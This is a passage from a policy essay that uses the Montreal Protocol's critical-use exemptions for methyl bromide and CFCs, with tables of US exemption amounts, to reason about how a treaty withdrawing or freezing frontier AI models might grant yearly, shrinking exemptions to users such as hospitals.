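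The treaty also allowed "critical use" exemptions after 2005. A government could request one if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and users had no feasible alternative. CFC exemptions had required a use to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. The US government insisted that the treaty's experts respect the difference between the two tests. The California Strawberry Commission, a growers' body, helped pay for the economic research behind the American claims of disruption. When other members resisted the first request in 2003, the American delegation warned that refusing it could break up the domestic coalition that let the delegation make progress in international bodies.

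Each exemption lasted one calendar year. Growers and food companies applied to the EPA with evidence on alternatives, and officials decided which uses to put forward. The treaty's experts reviewed the national request, and the members voted on it. The whole process took up to three years. The table shows what members authorised for the United States. The figures to 2013 were converted into tonnes from the percentages in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

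| Year | Share of 1991 consumption | Tonnes, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 37% | 9,400 |
| 2006 | 32% | 8,200 |
| 2007 | 26% | 6,600 |
| 2008 | 21% | 5,400 |
| 2009 | 16.7% | 4,300 |
| 2010 | 12.7% | 3,200 |
| 2011 | 8.1% | 2,100 |
| 2012 | 4.0% | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 2.2% | 560 |
| 2014 | 1.7% | 440 |
| 2015 | 1.5% | 380 |
| 2016 | 0.9% | 235 |

The amount fell by an average of 28 per cent a year. The exemptions totalled about 42,000 tonnes, or some 20 months of consumption at the 1991 rate. The United States received no exemptions for new production after 2016. The members' list for 2019 and 2020 contained only small uses in Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

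### Whether the exemptions kept up the pressure

Because some use was still permitted, people kept asking for more. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005), the agency authorised another 611 tonnes from existing stocks in August 2005, eight months into the first exemption year. Companies had started that year with about 13,000 tonnes in storage, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, more than the whole exemption, but the agency could not force distributors to sell to the growers who qualified. The golf course superintendents' association and growers of a dozen or so crops that had lost their exemptions, or never had one, applied again for 2016.

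Most of their requests failed. The EPA explained in the Federal Register (2015) that these applicants had feasible alternatives. The number of uses the government put forward fell from 17 for 2006 to two for 2016 (California strawberries and dry-cured pork) and one for 2017. Other users had stopped applying, including California's date growers, rice millers and pet-food makers.

International review accounts for only a small part of the decline. Between 2005 and 2013, members approved 86 to 95 per cent of what the United States requested each year, while the request fell from 39 per cent of 1991 consumption to 2.5 per cent. Most of the reduction therefore happened before the United States submitted its requests, as farmers switched to alternatives and officials rejected weak applications. The prospect of review may have made officials stricter, but that effect can't be separated from the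 effect of better alternatives using these figures. By 2014 demand was so low that companies failed to sell about a fifth of the methyl bromide they had made or imported for critical uses.

A separate exemption for the same chemical helps show what renewal added. Shippers may use methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods such as logs, and they don't have to prove each year that they need it, nor do members vote on this use each year. This use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide, while members had phased out 99 per cent of the other controlled uses by 2018, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2019). The comparison is imperfect because importing countries often require fumigation, and some shippers have no approved alternative.

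The growers' influence was greatest between 1998 and 2005, when Congress delayed the American deadline and members granted the largest exemption. It declined as growers switched to other methods and no longer needed the exemption. This is evidence against the idea that any permitted use will gradually weaken a ban. It is weaker evidence about AI, because companies under a freeze might grow more dependent on the frozen models each year.

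### What differed between the chemicals

| | CFCs | Methyl bromide on farms | Methyl bromide in shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available within a few years, many from the same producers | Available for most crops, from other suppliers | Available for some goods |
| What users had to prove | Need for health, safety or the functioning of society | Market disruption and no feasible alternative, every year | Nothing at annual review |
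| End date in rich countries | 1996 | 2005, with exemptions until members stopped granting them | None |

The availability of substitutes seems to have mattered most, because it determined whether producers and users fought the other two rules. The published date also mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe quote an electronics manager whose company preferred to change at its own pace because "the writing was on the wall". For farm use of methyl bromide, yearly renewal partly made up for a weak end date. Neither the treaty nor American law set an end date for critical uses, but the amounts still shrank because each exemption lapsed unless somebody justified a new one.

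### Substitutes for a frozen model

When the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, their users received a replacement that did the same job with much less harm to the ozone layer. People who want an AI treaty often cite the protocol as proof that governments can give up a profitable technology, but a law that withdrew today's models while successors were forbidden would leave users to rely on narrower software and human labour.

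Selling narrower software would put a developer closer to DuPont's position. A developer could train small models, within the legal limit, to read invoices or translate contracts, and a withdrawal would create customers for these models. The companies that now sell frontier models have the engineers and customer lists to lead that market. But they would probably earn far less from it than from frontier models, and DuPont's support depended on expecting to earn more. Smaller software companies would gain the most and might defend the withdrawal, but they have less political influence.

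Human labour costs more than the model, but how much that matters depends on the user. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so manufacturers could absorb the cost of a much more expensive chemical. The insurer may be able to do the same. Suppose a clerk paid €30 an hour takes half an hour to assess a claim, and the average claim pays out €2,000. Replacing the model with clerks would add €15 per claim, less than 1 per cent of the payout. The invoice company could not absorb a similar increase, because its whole business is reading documents cheaply. The insurer would also find it much harder to find enough trained clerks than to pay them, because every other insurer would be looking for clerks on the same day.

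A withdrawal could therefore copy the critical-use system for users with no workable substitute. A hospital might receive a year's allowance of inference on a withdrawn model for a named task, which would end on 31 December unless the hospital showed that it still needed the model. The regulator could require a plan for switching to other software and reduce the allowance as that software improved. The user would carry the burden of proof, unlike under a freeze.

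Drafters should avoid the market-disruption test. The insurer and thousands of other companies could meet it by showing that foreign rivals still had better tools. The stricter CFC test would admit some hospital uses and exclude most commercial ones. The experts who judge applications also need to be independent of companies that profit from renewal. This will be difficult in AI because the people who know the models best often work for the companies that developed them or own shares in those companies.

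The three-year application process would be too slow for emergencies, and a small clinic might not be able to afford the paperwork. A regulator could handle similar users as a group, as the EPA did with strawberry growers. It would also have to decide who runs the model. If only a few hospitals still used the model, their fees might not cover the cost of running it, so the government might have to pay the provider or run the model itself.
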